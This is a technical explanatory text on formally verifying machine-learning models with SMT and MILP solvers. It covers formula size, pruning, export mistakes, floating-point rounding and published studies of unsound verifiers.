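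The solver ksmt, whose developers include Brauße and Korovin, treats the linear part of the formula exactly. It looks for a point that satisfies all linear constraints, then evaluates the nonlinear ones there as precisely as necessary. If the point violates one, ksmt adds a linear constraint that excludes a region around the point and searches again. These added constraints resemble the tangents for the quadratic, but the method works for exponentials, sines and other functions that a computer can evaluate to any precision. The developers proved that ksmt also gives one of the two answers above for every formula with bounded variables.

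The tolerance δ applies to each equation separately, so the error grows through the layers of a network. In the tanh network with three hidden layers, each neuron has two equations, one for its sum and one for its output. The error can be up to 2δ after the first hidden layer, 8δ after the second, 26δ after the third and 79δ at the output. With δ = 0.001, a delta-sat answer may rely on an output that differs by up to 0.079 from the one the network computes.

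The same letter has a different meaning in SMLP's search for settings that tolerate disturbances. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin describe a loop of two queries in *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization*. Suppose the quadratic model's y should be at least 2.1 at the chosen x and everywhere within 0.1 of it. The first query might propose x = 0.7, where y is 2.12. The second query then finds x = 0.6, where y is only 2.08, so the loop excludes every x within 0.1 of 0.6. The next proposal, 0.8, fails because y is also below 2.1 at x = 0.9. The third, 0.75, succeeds because y is at least 2.105 between 0.65 and 0.85.

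The loop widens each excluded region by a small distance δ, so that the search can't keep trying settings ever closer to the region's edge. If the loop ends without finding a setting, every candidate has a counterexample in its neighbourhood or within δ of that neighbourhood. dReal also uses a tolerance, but applies it to the constraints rather than the settings.

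## How formula size trades against solving time and accuracy

Suppose an engineer wants to predict one number from eight measurements and then prove something about the predictions. The engineer could train a decision tree of depth 15, a polynomial of degree 2, or a network with two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons each. Their formulas have these sizes:

| Model | Numbers in the formula | Conditions | Combinations of conditions, at most |
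|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, depth 15 | 65,535 | 32,767 | 32,768 |
| Quadratic | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Network, 16 + 16 neurons | 433 | 32 | 4.3 billion |

The tree can have up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves, each with an output, and 32,767 comparisons, each with a threshold. The quadratic has 45 coefficients, one per term. The network has 433 weights and constants, with 144 in the first layer (16 neurons, each with eight weights and a constant), 272 in the second (16 × 17) and 17 in the output.

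The figures for the tree are upper limits. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so this one needs at least 32,768 examples to reach its full size. Brauße and colleagues also set a maximum depth of 15 in the quick-start example of the SMLP manual, but their data table has only ten rows, so that tree has at most ten leaves.

### Length, case splits and solving time

The tree's formula is about 150 times as long as the network's but much easier to check. A computer can check a limit on the tree's output in well under a second, with one pass over the leaves, whereas the network's 32 conditions allow up to 4.3 billion activation patterns.

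With eight inputs, not all of these patterns can occur. Each first-layer neuron switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, and 16 such boundaries cut an eight-dimensional space into at most 39,203 regions. The second layer can cut each region into at most 39,203 pieces, so the total is at most about 1.5 billion. With five inputs, the limit falls to 6,885², or about 47 million, for the same 32 ReLUs.

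The quadratic has the shortest formula. The general method for products of variables can fail with eight inputs, but some properties can be checked by finding the quadratic's maximum over a box. At the maximum, each input is at its lower limit, at its upper limit, or at a point in between where the slope with respect to that input is zero. That gives 3⁸ = 6,561 cases, each with a small system of linear equations to solve, so finding the maximum is quick.

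The property being checked matters as much as the model. If the property compares two inputs, the formula needs two copies of the model. The tree then has about a billion pairs of leaves, which is still manageable, but the two copies of the network have 64 ReLUs and up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ activation patterns.

For networks, the number of unstable neurons is a better guide to solving time than the length of the formula. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on tightening the bounds on neurons, states that the worst-case search grows like K to the power U, where U is the number of unstable neurons and K is the number of linear pieces in each one's activation function. A ReLU has two pieces, so making one ReLU neuron stable halves the worst case, and making ten stable divides it by 1,024. If 16 straight segments replace each tanh curve, every neuron that stays within one segment divides the worst case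 by 16.

### One model for all outputs or one for each

For a system with several outputs, SMLP lets the user train either one model that predicts all of them or a separate model for each. According to Brauße and colleagues, separate models are likely to be more accurate, while a shared model gives a smaller formula, at least if the training settings are the same.

For two outputs, two separate networks of the size above have 866 parameters and 64 ReLUs in total. A shared network adds only a second output neuron with 17 parameters, for a total of 450 parameters and 32 ReLUs. The formula for the separate networks is about twice as long, but it has about 4.3 billion times as many possible ReLU on/off patterns.

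This difference matters only for properties that involve both outputs, such as a limit on their average. If the property concerns one output, the query can leave out the other network, and the formula has 433 parameters and 32 ReLUs with either design. Separate networks can also be smaller. Two networks with eight neurons in each hidden layer have 306 parameters and 32 ReLUs together, so their formula is no larger than the shared one. Whether they are more accurate depends on the data, and the engineer has to train both versions to find out.

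A single tree that predicts both outputs stores two constants in each leaf, so it has as many combinations as leaves. Two separate trees with 1,000 leaves each can have up to a million combinations. A quadratic has 45 coefficients per output, and an ordinary least-squares fit finds the same ones whether the outputs are fitted together or separately.

### Fewer and shallower trees

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how checking time grows with the size of an ensemble. They trained random forests, whose trees each learn from a random part of the data and then vote. Each forest had 5, 11, 25, 56 or 125 trees, with a maximum depth of 3, 4, 5, 7 or 9. For each test example, a solver determined whether a small change to the inputs could make the forest misclassify it. They adjusted the size of the change until about 10% of the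 examples that the forest had classified correctly could be misclassified. They used the zero-one encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues and the open-source MILP solver SCIP, on one processor core with a limit of 12 hours per run.

The solving time grew exponentially, or like a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the checks from 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. If time grew in proportion to the number of trees, the speedup would be 10 times, and if it grew with the cube, 1,000 times.

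These savings came from using a smaller forest to estimate how large a change a larger one withstands. A proof about the small forest doesn't apply to the large one, so an engineer who wants proofs has to deploy the small forest and accept its accuracy, which may be lower. Forests that Gerlach and colleagues tuned for accuracy gave results similar to those of the largest forests in the grid, which suggests that the most accurate models are also among the slowest to check.

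Boosted ensembles, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, took about a tenth as long to verify as random forests. But ordinary boosting was less accurate on all six datasets, by 1 to 7 percentage points. Because the researchers tuned each method's settings separately, they could not tell how much of the speedup came from smaller trees and how much from the structure of the formula.

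Robust Boost, a boosting method, is trained to account for small changes to the inputs. It matched or beat the ordinary random forest's accuracy on five of the six datasets and came within 3 percentage points on the sixth. It was often faster to verify than the forests, but it took between 11 and 2,823 seconds to train, whereas the forests took less than one.

### Pruning an ensemble without changing its answers

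Pruning means removing parts of a model after training. If a classifier uses only the sign of the sum of two trees, and one tree outputs 3 or −3 while the other outputs 1 or −1, the second tree can never change the sign. Removing it therefore doesn't change any answer.

*PINE* (Yajima and Matsui, 2026) describes how to find such trees in larger ensembles. Each tree gets a weight, and the aim is to set as many weights as possible to zero. One step finds the sparsest weights that keep the predicted class the same on a list of inputs. A MILP solver then searches for an input on which the old and new ensembles predict different classes. If it finds one, that input joins the list and both steps repeat. If none exists, the two ensembles predict the same class for every input. FIPE, an earlier method, works this way.

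Agreement everywhere is a strict requirement because it includes inputs that never occur. FIPE had to preserve the prediction for a person in a census dataset who had never married and whose family role was "wife", and for a defendant in a criminal justice dataset with both no prior offences and more than three. PINE requires agreement only on plausible inputs. It fits a simple probability model to the data and uses a separate part of the data to set a threshold, so that a new input from the same source counts as plausible with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α.

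Yajima and Matsui tested PINE on 12 datasets with ensembles of 30 boosted trees of depth 2. With α = 0.05, it removed 44.6% of the trees on average, and the pruned ensembles gave the original answer on 99.96% of the test examples. With α = 0.8, it removed 67.8%, and the agreement was 99.15%, but the guarantee at that setting is much weaker, covering as little as 20% of future inputs.

Pruning itself takes time, because each round solves a MILP problem about the whole ensemble. These are averages over the 12 datasets at α = 0.8:

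| Trees | Depth | Trees removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 66.9% | 3.82 s |
| 30 | 3 | 51.1% | 21.77 s |
| 30 | 4 | 38.3% | 180.36 s |
| 30 | 5 | 34.4% | 932.75 s |
| 10 | 3 | 39.2% | 1.89 s |
| 50 | 3 | 47.0% | 755.46 s |

At depth 5, PINE removed almost nothing on six of the 12 datasets. Deeper trees have more local effects, so almost every tree affects the output for some inputs. Increasing the depth from 2 to 5 multiplies the maximum number of leaves by 8 and the time by 244, while increasing the number of trees from 10 to 50 multiplies the leaves by only 5 but the time by 400. For a given number of leaves, a few deep trees, or at the extreme a single tree, seem easier for the solver than many shallow ones.

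This kind of pruning preserves the predicted class but not the number behind it, which is a serious limitation for the engineer's regression model. In the example with two trees, dropping the second changes a sum of 4 or 2 to 3, so a proof that the pruned model never exceeds 3.5 would not hold for the original. For a classifier, a proof about an ensemble pruned with FIPE holds for the original on all inputs, but with PINE it holds only on plausible ones. Since pruning requires solving problems of the same type as verification, it is worthwhile mainly when many queries will follow.

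Pruning that aims only at accuracy does not guarantee that individual predictions stay the same. The three such methods that Yajima and Matsui tested kept accuracy close to the original on a diabetes dataset but changed some predictions, even for plausible inputs.

### Removing weights and neurons from networks

Engineers can shrink a network by removing individual weights or whole neurons. Removing half of the neurons in each hidden layer of the example network cuts the parameters from 433 to 153 and the possible activation patterns from 4.3 billion to 65,536. Removing half of the weights instead also shortens the formula, but it may leave all 32 ReLUs in place.

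*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of pruning on more than 1,000 networks with between 10,000 and 200,000 parameters. Most of the networks learned a smooth test function of two inputs with several hills and valleys. A MILP solver then searched for the lowest output over the whole input range. The researchers removed the parts with the smallest weights in several rounds, retraining the network between rounds. They also tried structured perspective regularisation (SPR), a training penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together.

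This is how much each kind of pruning reduced the number of zero-one variables:

| Removed | Share removed | Fewer zero-one variables |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 80% | 13% to 32% |
| Weights | 99% | 61% to 98% |
| Neurons | 60% | 56% to 61% |
| Neurons, with SPR | 60% | 63% to 74% |

Weight pruning removes a neuron only when it deletes all of the neuron's incoming weights or all of its outgoing weights. A neuron with no incoming weights has a constant output, so it can be removed without changing the function by adding its constant contribution to the next layer's biases.

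Pruning also tightens the bounds on the remaining neurons. In the small network discussed earlier, the first neuron was unstable because its sum, 2x₁ − x₂, could be negative. Removing the second weight makes the neuron stable, because the sum becomes 2x₁, which is never negative. Lastruccio and colleagues prove that setting weights to zero never widens the range that interval arithmetic gives for any neuron. Retraining changes the other weights and could widen the range again, but in their experiments the ranges kept shrinking. The effect grows from layer to layer. In the largest network with 20 narrow layers, the average range was about 10¹⁰ wide before pruning, although the function it had learned has single-digit values. With SPR and 60% of the neurons removed, the ranges shrank by up to ten orders of magnitude.

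Pruning made the solver 10 to 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains on the largest networks. Without pruning, networks with 50,000 or more parameters increasingly hit the two-hour limit. Networks with 200,000 parameters became solvable after the researchers removed 60% of neurons with SPR, 80% of neurons without it, or 99% of weights.

The effect of pruning on accuracy varied widely. Before pruning, the average error was between 0.9% and 1.9% of the true value for networks with 10,000 parameters and between 0.3% and 0.4% for those with 200,000. Large networks lost little accuracy when pruned, and removing a modest share of the weights even made some small networks slightly more accurate. The worst case was a small network with seven narrow layers, whose error rose by up to 70 percentage points after it lost 99% of its weights. In a narrow layer, removing a few weights can cut a path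 from the inputs to the output. Wide, shallow networks were the fastest to solve at every size and lost the least accuracy when the researchers removed weights or neurons without SPR.

Ordinary penalties on large weights during training also make pruning easier. At one moderate strength, a penalty on squared weights raised the median error by 0.5% under weight pruning, while a penalty on absolute weights raised it by 8.4%. Making either penalty a hundred times stronger gave the shortest solving times but left the networks useless as predictors.

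A second test used a chemical plant that turns natural gas, steam and air into a hydrogen-rich mixture. The network predicted 13 quantities from two settings, and the solver looked for the settings that gave the most hydrogen while limiting nitrogen to 34%. Without pruning, the solver often reached the two-hour limit on the larger networks. After enough pruning, it took seconds or less, with errors mostly below 1%. Weight pruning gave the best combinations of speed and accuracy in this test, whereas SPR had often been better on the test function, so it is worth trying more than one method. Both tasks had only two inputs, and the gains may differ with eight.

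Training can also directly encourage stable neurons. In 2018, Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for neurons whose lower bound is negative and whose upper bound is positive. Reducing the penalty moves both bounds to the same side of zero, which removes the case split but keeps the neuron in the network.

### When the original network has to stay

Sometimes the engineer can't replace the network, because it is already in use or because the question is about that specific network. Pham, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks*, use a pruned copy to search for counterexamples. Whenever the solver finds a candidate, a program runs the original network on the same input. If the original also violates the property, the counterexample is genuine and the search can stop.

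The tests covered 160 problems with image classifiers, each with several pruned copies and a limit of 300 seconds. The method worked best when pruning removed the smallest individual weights. It also worked better without the retraining that normally follows pruning, even though the copy was then a worse classifier. A plausible reason is that retraining restores accuracy by changing the remaining weights, which can move the copy further from the original function.

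The copy of the network is useful only for finding counterexamples. Even if the solver proves that the copy has no violation, the original may still have one, and ruling that out requires a query on the original.

### Fitting a short formula directly

Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits the data, such as y = 2·tanh(x₁²) + 0.5·x₁x₂, without first training a large model. Most programs use genetic programming, which randomly changes and recombines a population of equations and keeps the ones that fit best. According to *SymbolNet* (Tsoi, Loncar and colleagues, 2024), the number of possible equations grows exponentially with their length, and most methods struggle with more than about ten inputs.

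SymbolNet handles more inputs by training a network whose activation functions are operations such as squares, sines and products. Training also adjusts a threshold for each weight, input and operation. It removes weights and inputs that fall below their thresholds and replaces complicated operations that fall below theirs with simpler ones, leaving an equation. Tsoi and colleagues applied the method to problems with 16, 784 and 3,072 inputs because they wanted models that run very fast on special hardware at the LHC particle accelerator.

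For the eight measurements, genetic programming may be enough, but a short equation isn't necessarily easy for a solver. An exponential or tanh usually requires approximation or a tolerance. With a sine over an unlimited range, whether a solution exists can be undecidable, because the zeros of the sine can encode whole numbers. The engineer can avoid these problems by allowing only sums, products, and perhaps maxima, but the equation may then be longer or fit worse.

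### Do simpler models predict worse?

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, argues that most methods reach similar accuracy on tabular data (rows of examples with named columns), and that models people can read generally lose no accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets.

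Other results lie in between. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which ensembles beat single trees and lists of rules on accuracy by a limited margin. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best model ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a sum of smooth functions, each of a single input.

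*XNNTab* (2025) shows that simpler models can be nearly as accurate as complex ones on some datasets and much less accurate on others. It compares several models on seven datasets, using a score between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. A single decision tree scored within 0.05 of a boosted ensemble on four datasets and beat a random forest on two. On another dataset, the tree scored 0.448 and the boosted ensemble 0.638. A linear model was within 0.04 of the boosted ensemble on three datasets and more than 0.4 behind on three others.

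A model that is easy for people to read can still be hard for a solver to check. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared nine readable kinds of regression model on 137 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression did best, followed by another additive model and by polynomials with few terms. Single trees with a maximum depth of 6 ranked lower, and linear models were near the bottom. This order is roughly the reverse of how easy the models are to check. Linear models and single trees are trivial for a solver, while the top models require long tables or nonlinear arithmetic, and Kumar's slowest query was on an Explainable Boosting Machine. Polynomials may be a good compromise when there are few inputs.

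### In what order to shrink a model

The engineer should start with the changes that cost no accuracy and turn to the others only if the solver is still too slow.

1. Make the question smaller. Narrow the input ranges, exclude impossible inputs such as the never-married wife, and leave out outputs that the property doesn't mention. Tighter bounds, a better encoding such as SART, or checking one tree at a time also leave the model as it is.

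2. Try the simplest kinds of model. A linear model, a single tree and a quadratic take minutes to train. If one of them comes close enough to a large ensemble on data that neither has seen, there is no need for the large formula.

3. Remove inputs that add little. SMLP includes a method that picks inputs that are closely related to the output but not to each other. The inputs that the property is about have to stay, because a model that ignores shaking will trivially satisfy "stronger shaking never lowers the risk".

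4. In an ensemble, reduce the number of trees before their depth. The measurements on PINE suggest that extra trees cost more time per leaf than extra depth. Gerlach and colleagues also found that, once a forest had enough trees, adding more hardly changed how large a disturbance it withstood, whereas depth often did.

5. In a network, remove neurons before individual weights, retrain, and measure the accuracy after each round. It is better to begin with a wide, shallow network than a deep, narrow one. Rounding the weights to a few bits can wait, since it shortens the numbers without necessarily removing any case splits.

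6. Run the proofs on the final version and put that version to use. Even a short round of retraining changes the weights, so earlier proofs no longer apply.

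## Where the formula and the running program compute different numbers

A proof about the final version of a model is still only a proof about its formula. The running program also prepares the raw input, computes in finite precision and often converts the result back into ordinary units. A careless export can leave one of these steps out of the formula or get it wrong. Even a perfect export does not remove rounding errors.

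### Mistakes in exporting the model

Neural networks usually receive scaled inputs. Suppose a network takes a groundwater depth g between 0.37 and 6.05 m, and the program maps this range to 0 to 1 by computing (g − 0.37)/5.68. The weights were trained on scaled numbers, so the formula needs this equation too. Without it, the condition "deeper than 5 m" becomes "scaled depth above 5", which is impossible for a number between 0 and 1. The solver then returns unsat, so the property looks proved. The correct condition is a scaled depth above 0.815. Limits on outputs must also be converted. If the training program subtracted 40 from every output and divided the result by 8, a limit of 60 on the real output is a limit of 2.5 on the network's output.

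The formula and the program can give different results if they number categories differently. A program that numbers soil types alphabetically gives clay 0, sand 1 and silt 2, so the tree condition "soil < 2" means clay or sand. If the model is exported using a table that also contains gravel, the codes become clay 0, gravel 1, sand 2 and silt 3, and the same condition means clay or gravel. Other models use one zero-one input per category. Their formula must require that exactly one of these inputs is 1, or the solver may return a site that is both clay and sand. OCEAN, a program that looks for the smallest change to an input that gives it a different class, includes this requirement in its *Mathematical Model*.

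In a text file exported from XGBoost, each comparison also lists the branch to take when the input is missing. A formula over real numbers has no such case, so a proof about it doesn't cover a record with a blank field. Adding a true/false variable for each input that may be missing can cover this case.

The base score, a starting constant that XGBoost stores apart from the trees, is also easy to leave out. XGBoost's tutorial *XGBoost from JSON* unintentionally shows the effect of omitting it. The model has one tree with two leaves, trained on 18 rows, of which 6 are positive. The exported leaves are 0.514 and −0.327, but the model's scores are −0.179 and −1.020. The difference is −0.693 in both cases, which is ln(6/12), the log-odds of 6 positive rows against 12 negative ones.

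A formula built from the exported tree alone produces both false sat and false unsat results. Given a query for a positive score, the solver returns sat because one leaf is 0.514, although the real model never scores above zero. Running the model on the input the solver returns exposes this error. Given a query for a score below −0.5, the solver returns unsat because the lowest leaf is −0.327. The real model scores −1.020 on 12 of its 18 training rows, but an unsat result includes no input that could be run to reveal the error.

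Older versions of XGBoost started by default from a probability of 0.5, whose log-odds are zero, so leaving out the constant didn't change the scores. The tutorial's commentary still describes the two sets of scores as equal, although every comparison printed beside it is FALSE. A library update can therefore break an export script that used to be correct.

### A threshold of 0.1

A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 64-bit number has 53, so the two formats round 0.1 differently:

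```
0.1 as a 64-bit number     0.100000000000000005551...
0.1 as a 32-bit number     0.100000001490116119384...
```

XGBoost stores its thresholds in 32 bits. Suppose a tree goes left if x < 0.1, and the input is 0.1 as a 64-bit number. The input is slightly smaller than the stored threshold, so a formula that compares them directly gives the left branch. The program first converts the input to 32 bits, which makes it equal to the threshold, so the program goes right.

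The same happens for every input between about 0.0999999978 and 0.1000000015. This range is narrow, but people often round measurements to one decimal, so many rows of a table may contain exactly 0.1.

The strip of inputs where the formula and the program disagree is wide for large whole numbers. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, the 32-bit format holds only even whole numbers. The tutorial's model uses dates written as numbers, with a threshold of 20180132. Converting the date 20180131 to 32-bit rounds it up to 20180132, which is not less than the threshold. Half of the 18 training rows have this date, and a formula that omits the conversion puts all of them in the wrong leaf.

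The exported constants need converting too. The *float precision* part of the manual for tidypredict, a package that translates trees into R or SQL, gives an example from Cubist, a program that learns rules. The training data contain the value 6.226, and the exported rule has the threshold 6.2259998. The stored 32-bit threshold is about 6.22599983, and 6.226 converts to the same number, so the program finds the input equal to the threshold. If the formula converts the input but reads the threshold as the decimal 6.2259998, the input is greater and the wrong rule applies. The tree libraries LightGBM and CatBoost keep their leaf values in 64 bits, which makes differences rarer but does not rule them out.

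To match the program, the formula should use the exact value of each 32-bit threshold as a fraction, which for 0.1 is 13421773/134217728. Its variable x should stand for the converted input, and the limits of the input range should be converted the same way. Otherwise the raw input 0.1 falls outside the range "x at most 0.1" when the program rounds it up to that fraction. Kumar cast thresholds and inputs to 32 bits for this reason. A proof over all real numbers in the range then covers every 32-bit number in it.

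According to the manual, data rarely fall on a threshold, except for rounded values, repeated measurements or the training data themselves. But a solver searches for any input that makes the formula true, so it may well return one exactly on a threshold.

### "Less than", "at most" and tolerances

XGBoost takes the left branch if x is less than the threshold, whereas scikit-learn takes it if x is at most the threshold. Using the wrong comparison in the formula changes the output only where x equals a threshold. But if x is an age in whole years, replacing "age < 18" with "age ≤ 18" moves every eighteen-year-old to the other branch. The mistake can also lead to a proof of a property that the program violates, if all the violating inputs lie on a threshold.

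MILP solvers lack strict inequalities partly because they look for a best solution, and a problem such as "make x as small as possible with x > 5" has none, because every candidate can be improved. OCEAN therefore encodes the left branch as x ≤ t and the right branch as x ≥ t + 0.000001. Two trees with nearby thresholds show what the gap between these limits can hide:

```
tree 1:   0 if x ≤ 0.5,          1 otherwise
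tree 2:   1 if x ≤ 0.5000005,    0 otherwise
```

The two trees' outputs sum to 2 at x = 0.5000003. In the MILP formula, however, the first tree outputs 1 only if x ≥ 0.500001, and the second only if x ≤ 0.5000005. No x satisfies both conditions, so the largest sum the solver can find is 1, and it wrongly reports a proof that the sum never exceeds 1.5. If all values of an input are around 0.000001, as with some chemical concentrations, the gap can remove whole branches.

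The gap can't simply be made smaller, because MILP solvers typically accept solutions that violate a constraint by up to 0.000001. The program converts its inputs to 32 bits, so "x > 0.5" means the same as "x is at least the next 32-bit number", which is about 0.50000006. A solver with that tolerance could accept x = 0.5 as meeting this constraint. Rescaling inputs with very small values helps. The encoding by Kantchelian and colleagues avoids the gap altogether when the rest of the problem does not need x.

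Scores need a tolerance as well. OCEAN requires the desired class to lead by at least 2⁻¹⁶, about 0.000015, over any class that would win a tie, so it can miss a change that produces a smaller lead. For another type of solver, OCEAN rounds the scores to whole numbers. This removes the need for a tolerance, because "greater than 3" is the same as "at least 4" for whole numbers, but the rounding can introduce a new error.

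### Rounding in the program that runs the model

Comparisons in a tree are exact once the numbers have the right format. Sums are not, because the program rounds the result of each addition and multiplication to the nearest number it can store. In 32 bits, the order of the operations can change the result:

| Calculation, from left to right | 32 bits | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
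| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 | 1 |

In 32-bit floating point, the program rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and loses the 1, because the sum needs 25 binary digits and the format holds only 24. In 64-bit floating point, the program keeps the 1 and matches the formula, and the same loss does not occur until 2⁵³ + 1.

Each 32-bit operation is off by at most a fraction 2⁻²⁴ of its result, or about 0.00000006, so the total error is usually tiny. The small ReLU network from the earlier examples has a largest output of 2.5, and its 32-bit output is off by less than 0.0000003. A proof that the output never exceeds 2.6 therefore also holds for the program. The error becomes a problem when large intermediate values cancel. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 0.0625 apart, so one addition can be off by 0.03. If a later step subtracts the million again, that error remains in a result that may be small.

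The formula does not determine the order of the additions, because it describes real numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. In the program, the order can depend on the library, the processor and the number of inputs processed at once. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing the same kind of layer in PyTorch and found that the five results usually differed slightly. Changes to the input of less than a millionth made the outputs fluctuate irregularly, even though no neuron switched between active and inactive.

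Jia and Rinard then tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a MILP solver, on two image classifiers. They used 32 images per classifier for which MIPVerify had proved that small changes could not alter the predicted class, and ran each classifier in five implementations. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a small change that made the running program predict a different class. The fastest implementation, which also rounds the most, accounts for 32 of the 82. The images were not typical, because Jia and Rinard had darkened them until MIPVerify could only just prove the property. MIPVerify's solver also rounds, so these cases do not show how much of the disagreement came from the program.

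Murray removed this ambiguity by using a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct and that computes in exact fractions, so any wrong certificate must come from rounding when the network runs. The certifier checks that an image's leading class is too far ahead for any change up to a given size to overturn the prediction. For three ordinarily trained classifiers, Murray found images with wrong certificates, but only for changes between 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. At the usual sizes for these classifiers, 0.14 to 0.3, the search found no wrong certificates among the certified test images.

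The result was different when Murray altered the weights of the three classifiers to make rounding errors much larger. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the certifier still certified most of the digit classifier's test images. The search found wrong certificates at the usual sizes for 24, 204 and 370 test images, or 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified ones. These are lower limits, because the search can miss cases. The wrong certificates are caused by the cancellation of large intermediate values. Exact arithmetic cannot reveal this problem because the values cancel without any error.

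Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on altered networks that classify handwritten digits. These networks behave differently depending on the numerical precision or the order of additions. With the same weights, one network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others, depending on the library, the processor and whether the program handled one image or ten at a time.

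Every configuration missed the altered behaviour in at least two of the four networks, and six missed it in three. Two networks were missed by every configuration. One of them behaves differently at 32-bit and 64-bit precision. The other depends on a rare order of additions, which did not occur in any of the eight settings that Szász and colleagues tried. Nobody has found such behaviour in a network from ordinary training, so the results matter most to anyone certifying a network from an untrusted supplier.

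Several of these verifiers do take rounding into account. They compute a lower and an upper limit for each sum, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The resulting interval always contains the exact sum, but it need not contain what the program computes in a different order. The sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ is an example in 32 bits:

```
verifier's order:   1 + 1 = 2        2 + 2^24 = 16777218     16777218 − 2^24 = 2
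program's order:    2^24 + 1 = 2^24     2^24 + 1 = 2^24      2^24 − 2^24 = 0
```

Every step in the verifier's order is exact, so the interval contains only 2 and excludes the program's result of 0. The exact sum is also 2, so more precision in the verifier does not help.

### Rounding in the solver

A solver that rounds can give a wrong answer about the formula itself, however the program computes. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) gave MIPVerify small networks with weights of 2⁵⁴ and more, so large that adding 1 no longer changes them in 64-bit floating point. They tried three MILP solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, on 8,500 combinations of weights. All three reported every problem as infeasible, the MILP equivalent of unsat, although each network had a counterexample.

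The user cannot easily prevent this, because the solver sets the order of the additions when it rearranges the constraints. Zombori and colleagues found that slightly changing the weights protects against this particular failure, but they expect that others exist.

Such wrong answers can also occur on ordinary data. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) studied certifiers that compute how much an image may change before its class can change. Rounding made some of the computed distances too large, and the researchers found images of a different class within those distances of unaltered test images.

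Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran current verifiers on nine problems with known answers from a competition set. Many verifiers first search for counterexamples by running the network, and Tsao and Talbot switched this search off. On the CPU, α,β-CROWN then returned unsat for two problems that have counterexamples. The GPU version of PyRAT, another verifier, made the same two mistakes. With its usual settings, α,β-CROWN had made no such mistakes on the whole set of 100 problems in the 2025 competition, which suggests that the search had been masking errors in the proof step.

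Tolerances can cause errors in the other direction when the bounds in a big-M formula are very wide. A MILP solver typically accepts q = 0.00001 as zero. If the upper bound u is 1,000,000, the constraint a ≤ u·q then allows an inactive neuron to output up to 10 instead of 0. The solver may report a counterexample on which the real network satisfies the property.

### Replaying counterexamples and testing agreement

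Kumar ran every counterexample through the real program. The solver may return a fraction such as 1/3, which has no exact 32-bit equivalent, and the nearest 32-bit number may lie on the other side of a threshold. Anyone running this check therefore has to convert the input and confirm that it still meets the conditions of the query before running the model.

For an XGBoost ensemble, we can avoid the problem by moving the counterexample to the lower corner of the box of inputs that share its output. The box contains this corner because the ensemble's conditions are "less than" and "at least", so the move leaves the score unchanged. The corner's coordinates are thresholds or limits of the range, which all have exact 32-bit values. However, a condition such as g > 5 may then require moving g back up to the next 32-bit number.

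The replay should start from the raw input, with its original units and category names, because starting from the formula's scaled and coded numbers would skip the steps where scaling and coding mistakes occur. A failed replay may come from an export mistake, a rounding difference or a deliberately approximate encoding, such as the strips that replace smooth activation functions.

For unsat answers, one has to compare the formula with the program on sample inputs instead. Kumar did this for the additive model on 20 test samples, and the scores agreed to within 10⁻¹². This test would almost certainly expose a missing constant, which shifts every score, but it could easily miss errors in a small part of the input space. If the formula were wrong on 1% of inputs, 20 random samples would all agree 82% of the time. With 300 samples, the chance of missing the error falls to 5%.

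Random samples rarely fall on a threshold, so it is better to choose some tests deliberately. Each comparison in a tree can be tested at its threshold and at the 32-bit numbers just below and just above it, with the other inputs set so that the program reaches that comparison. One more test per leaf checks the leaf's constant. Kumar's ensemble has 2,280 comparisons and 2,380 leaves, so this makes 9,220 tests, which take seconds to run. They can confirm that each tree is correct, which leaves only the base score and the rounding in the sum to check separately.

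### Exact solvers and outward rounding

The SMT solver that Kumar used for the trees computes with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. Solvers for neural networks usually don't use exact fractions, because computing with them is slow. Jia and Rinard point out that an exact MILP solver would not be enough, since the program that computes the bounds for the formula has to be exact too. Even then, the result would hold only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which the common libraries don't offer.

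Exact computation can be slow. For a classifier of small colour photographs, Tobler and colleagues' exact certifier took tens of hours to compute limits on how much the first layer can magnify a change. Murray computed the limits for the whole network in 19.5 seconds by using 64-bit numbers and adding a proven limit on the rounding error. Another option is to let the solver round its numbers and then to check the proof separately. Isac and colleagues record lists of multipliers that can be added up in exact fractions, whatever arithmetic the solver used to find them.

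Rounding outward also protects the solver from rounding errors, and it takes less computation. Tsao and Talbot built a solver that rounds outward and also runs on graphics processors. On their nine problems it gave no wrong answers, but it solved only two and reached the five-minute limit on the other seven. PyRAT, which rounds outward only in its version for ordinary processors, solved one.

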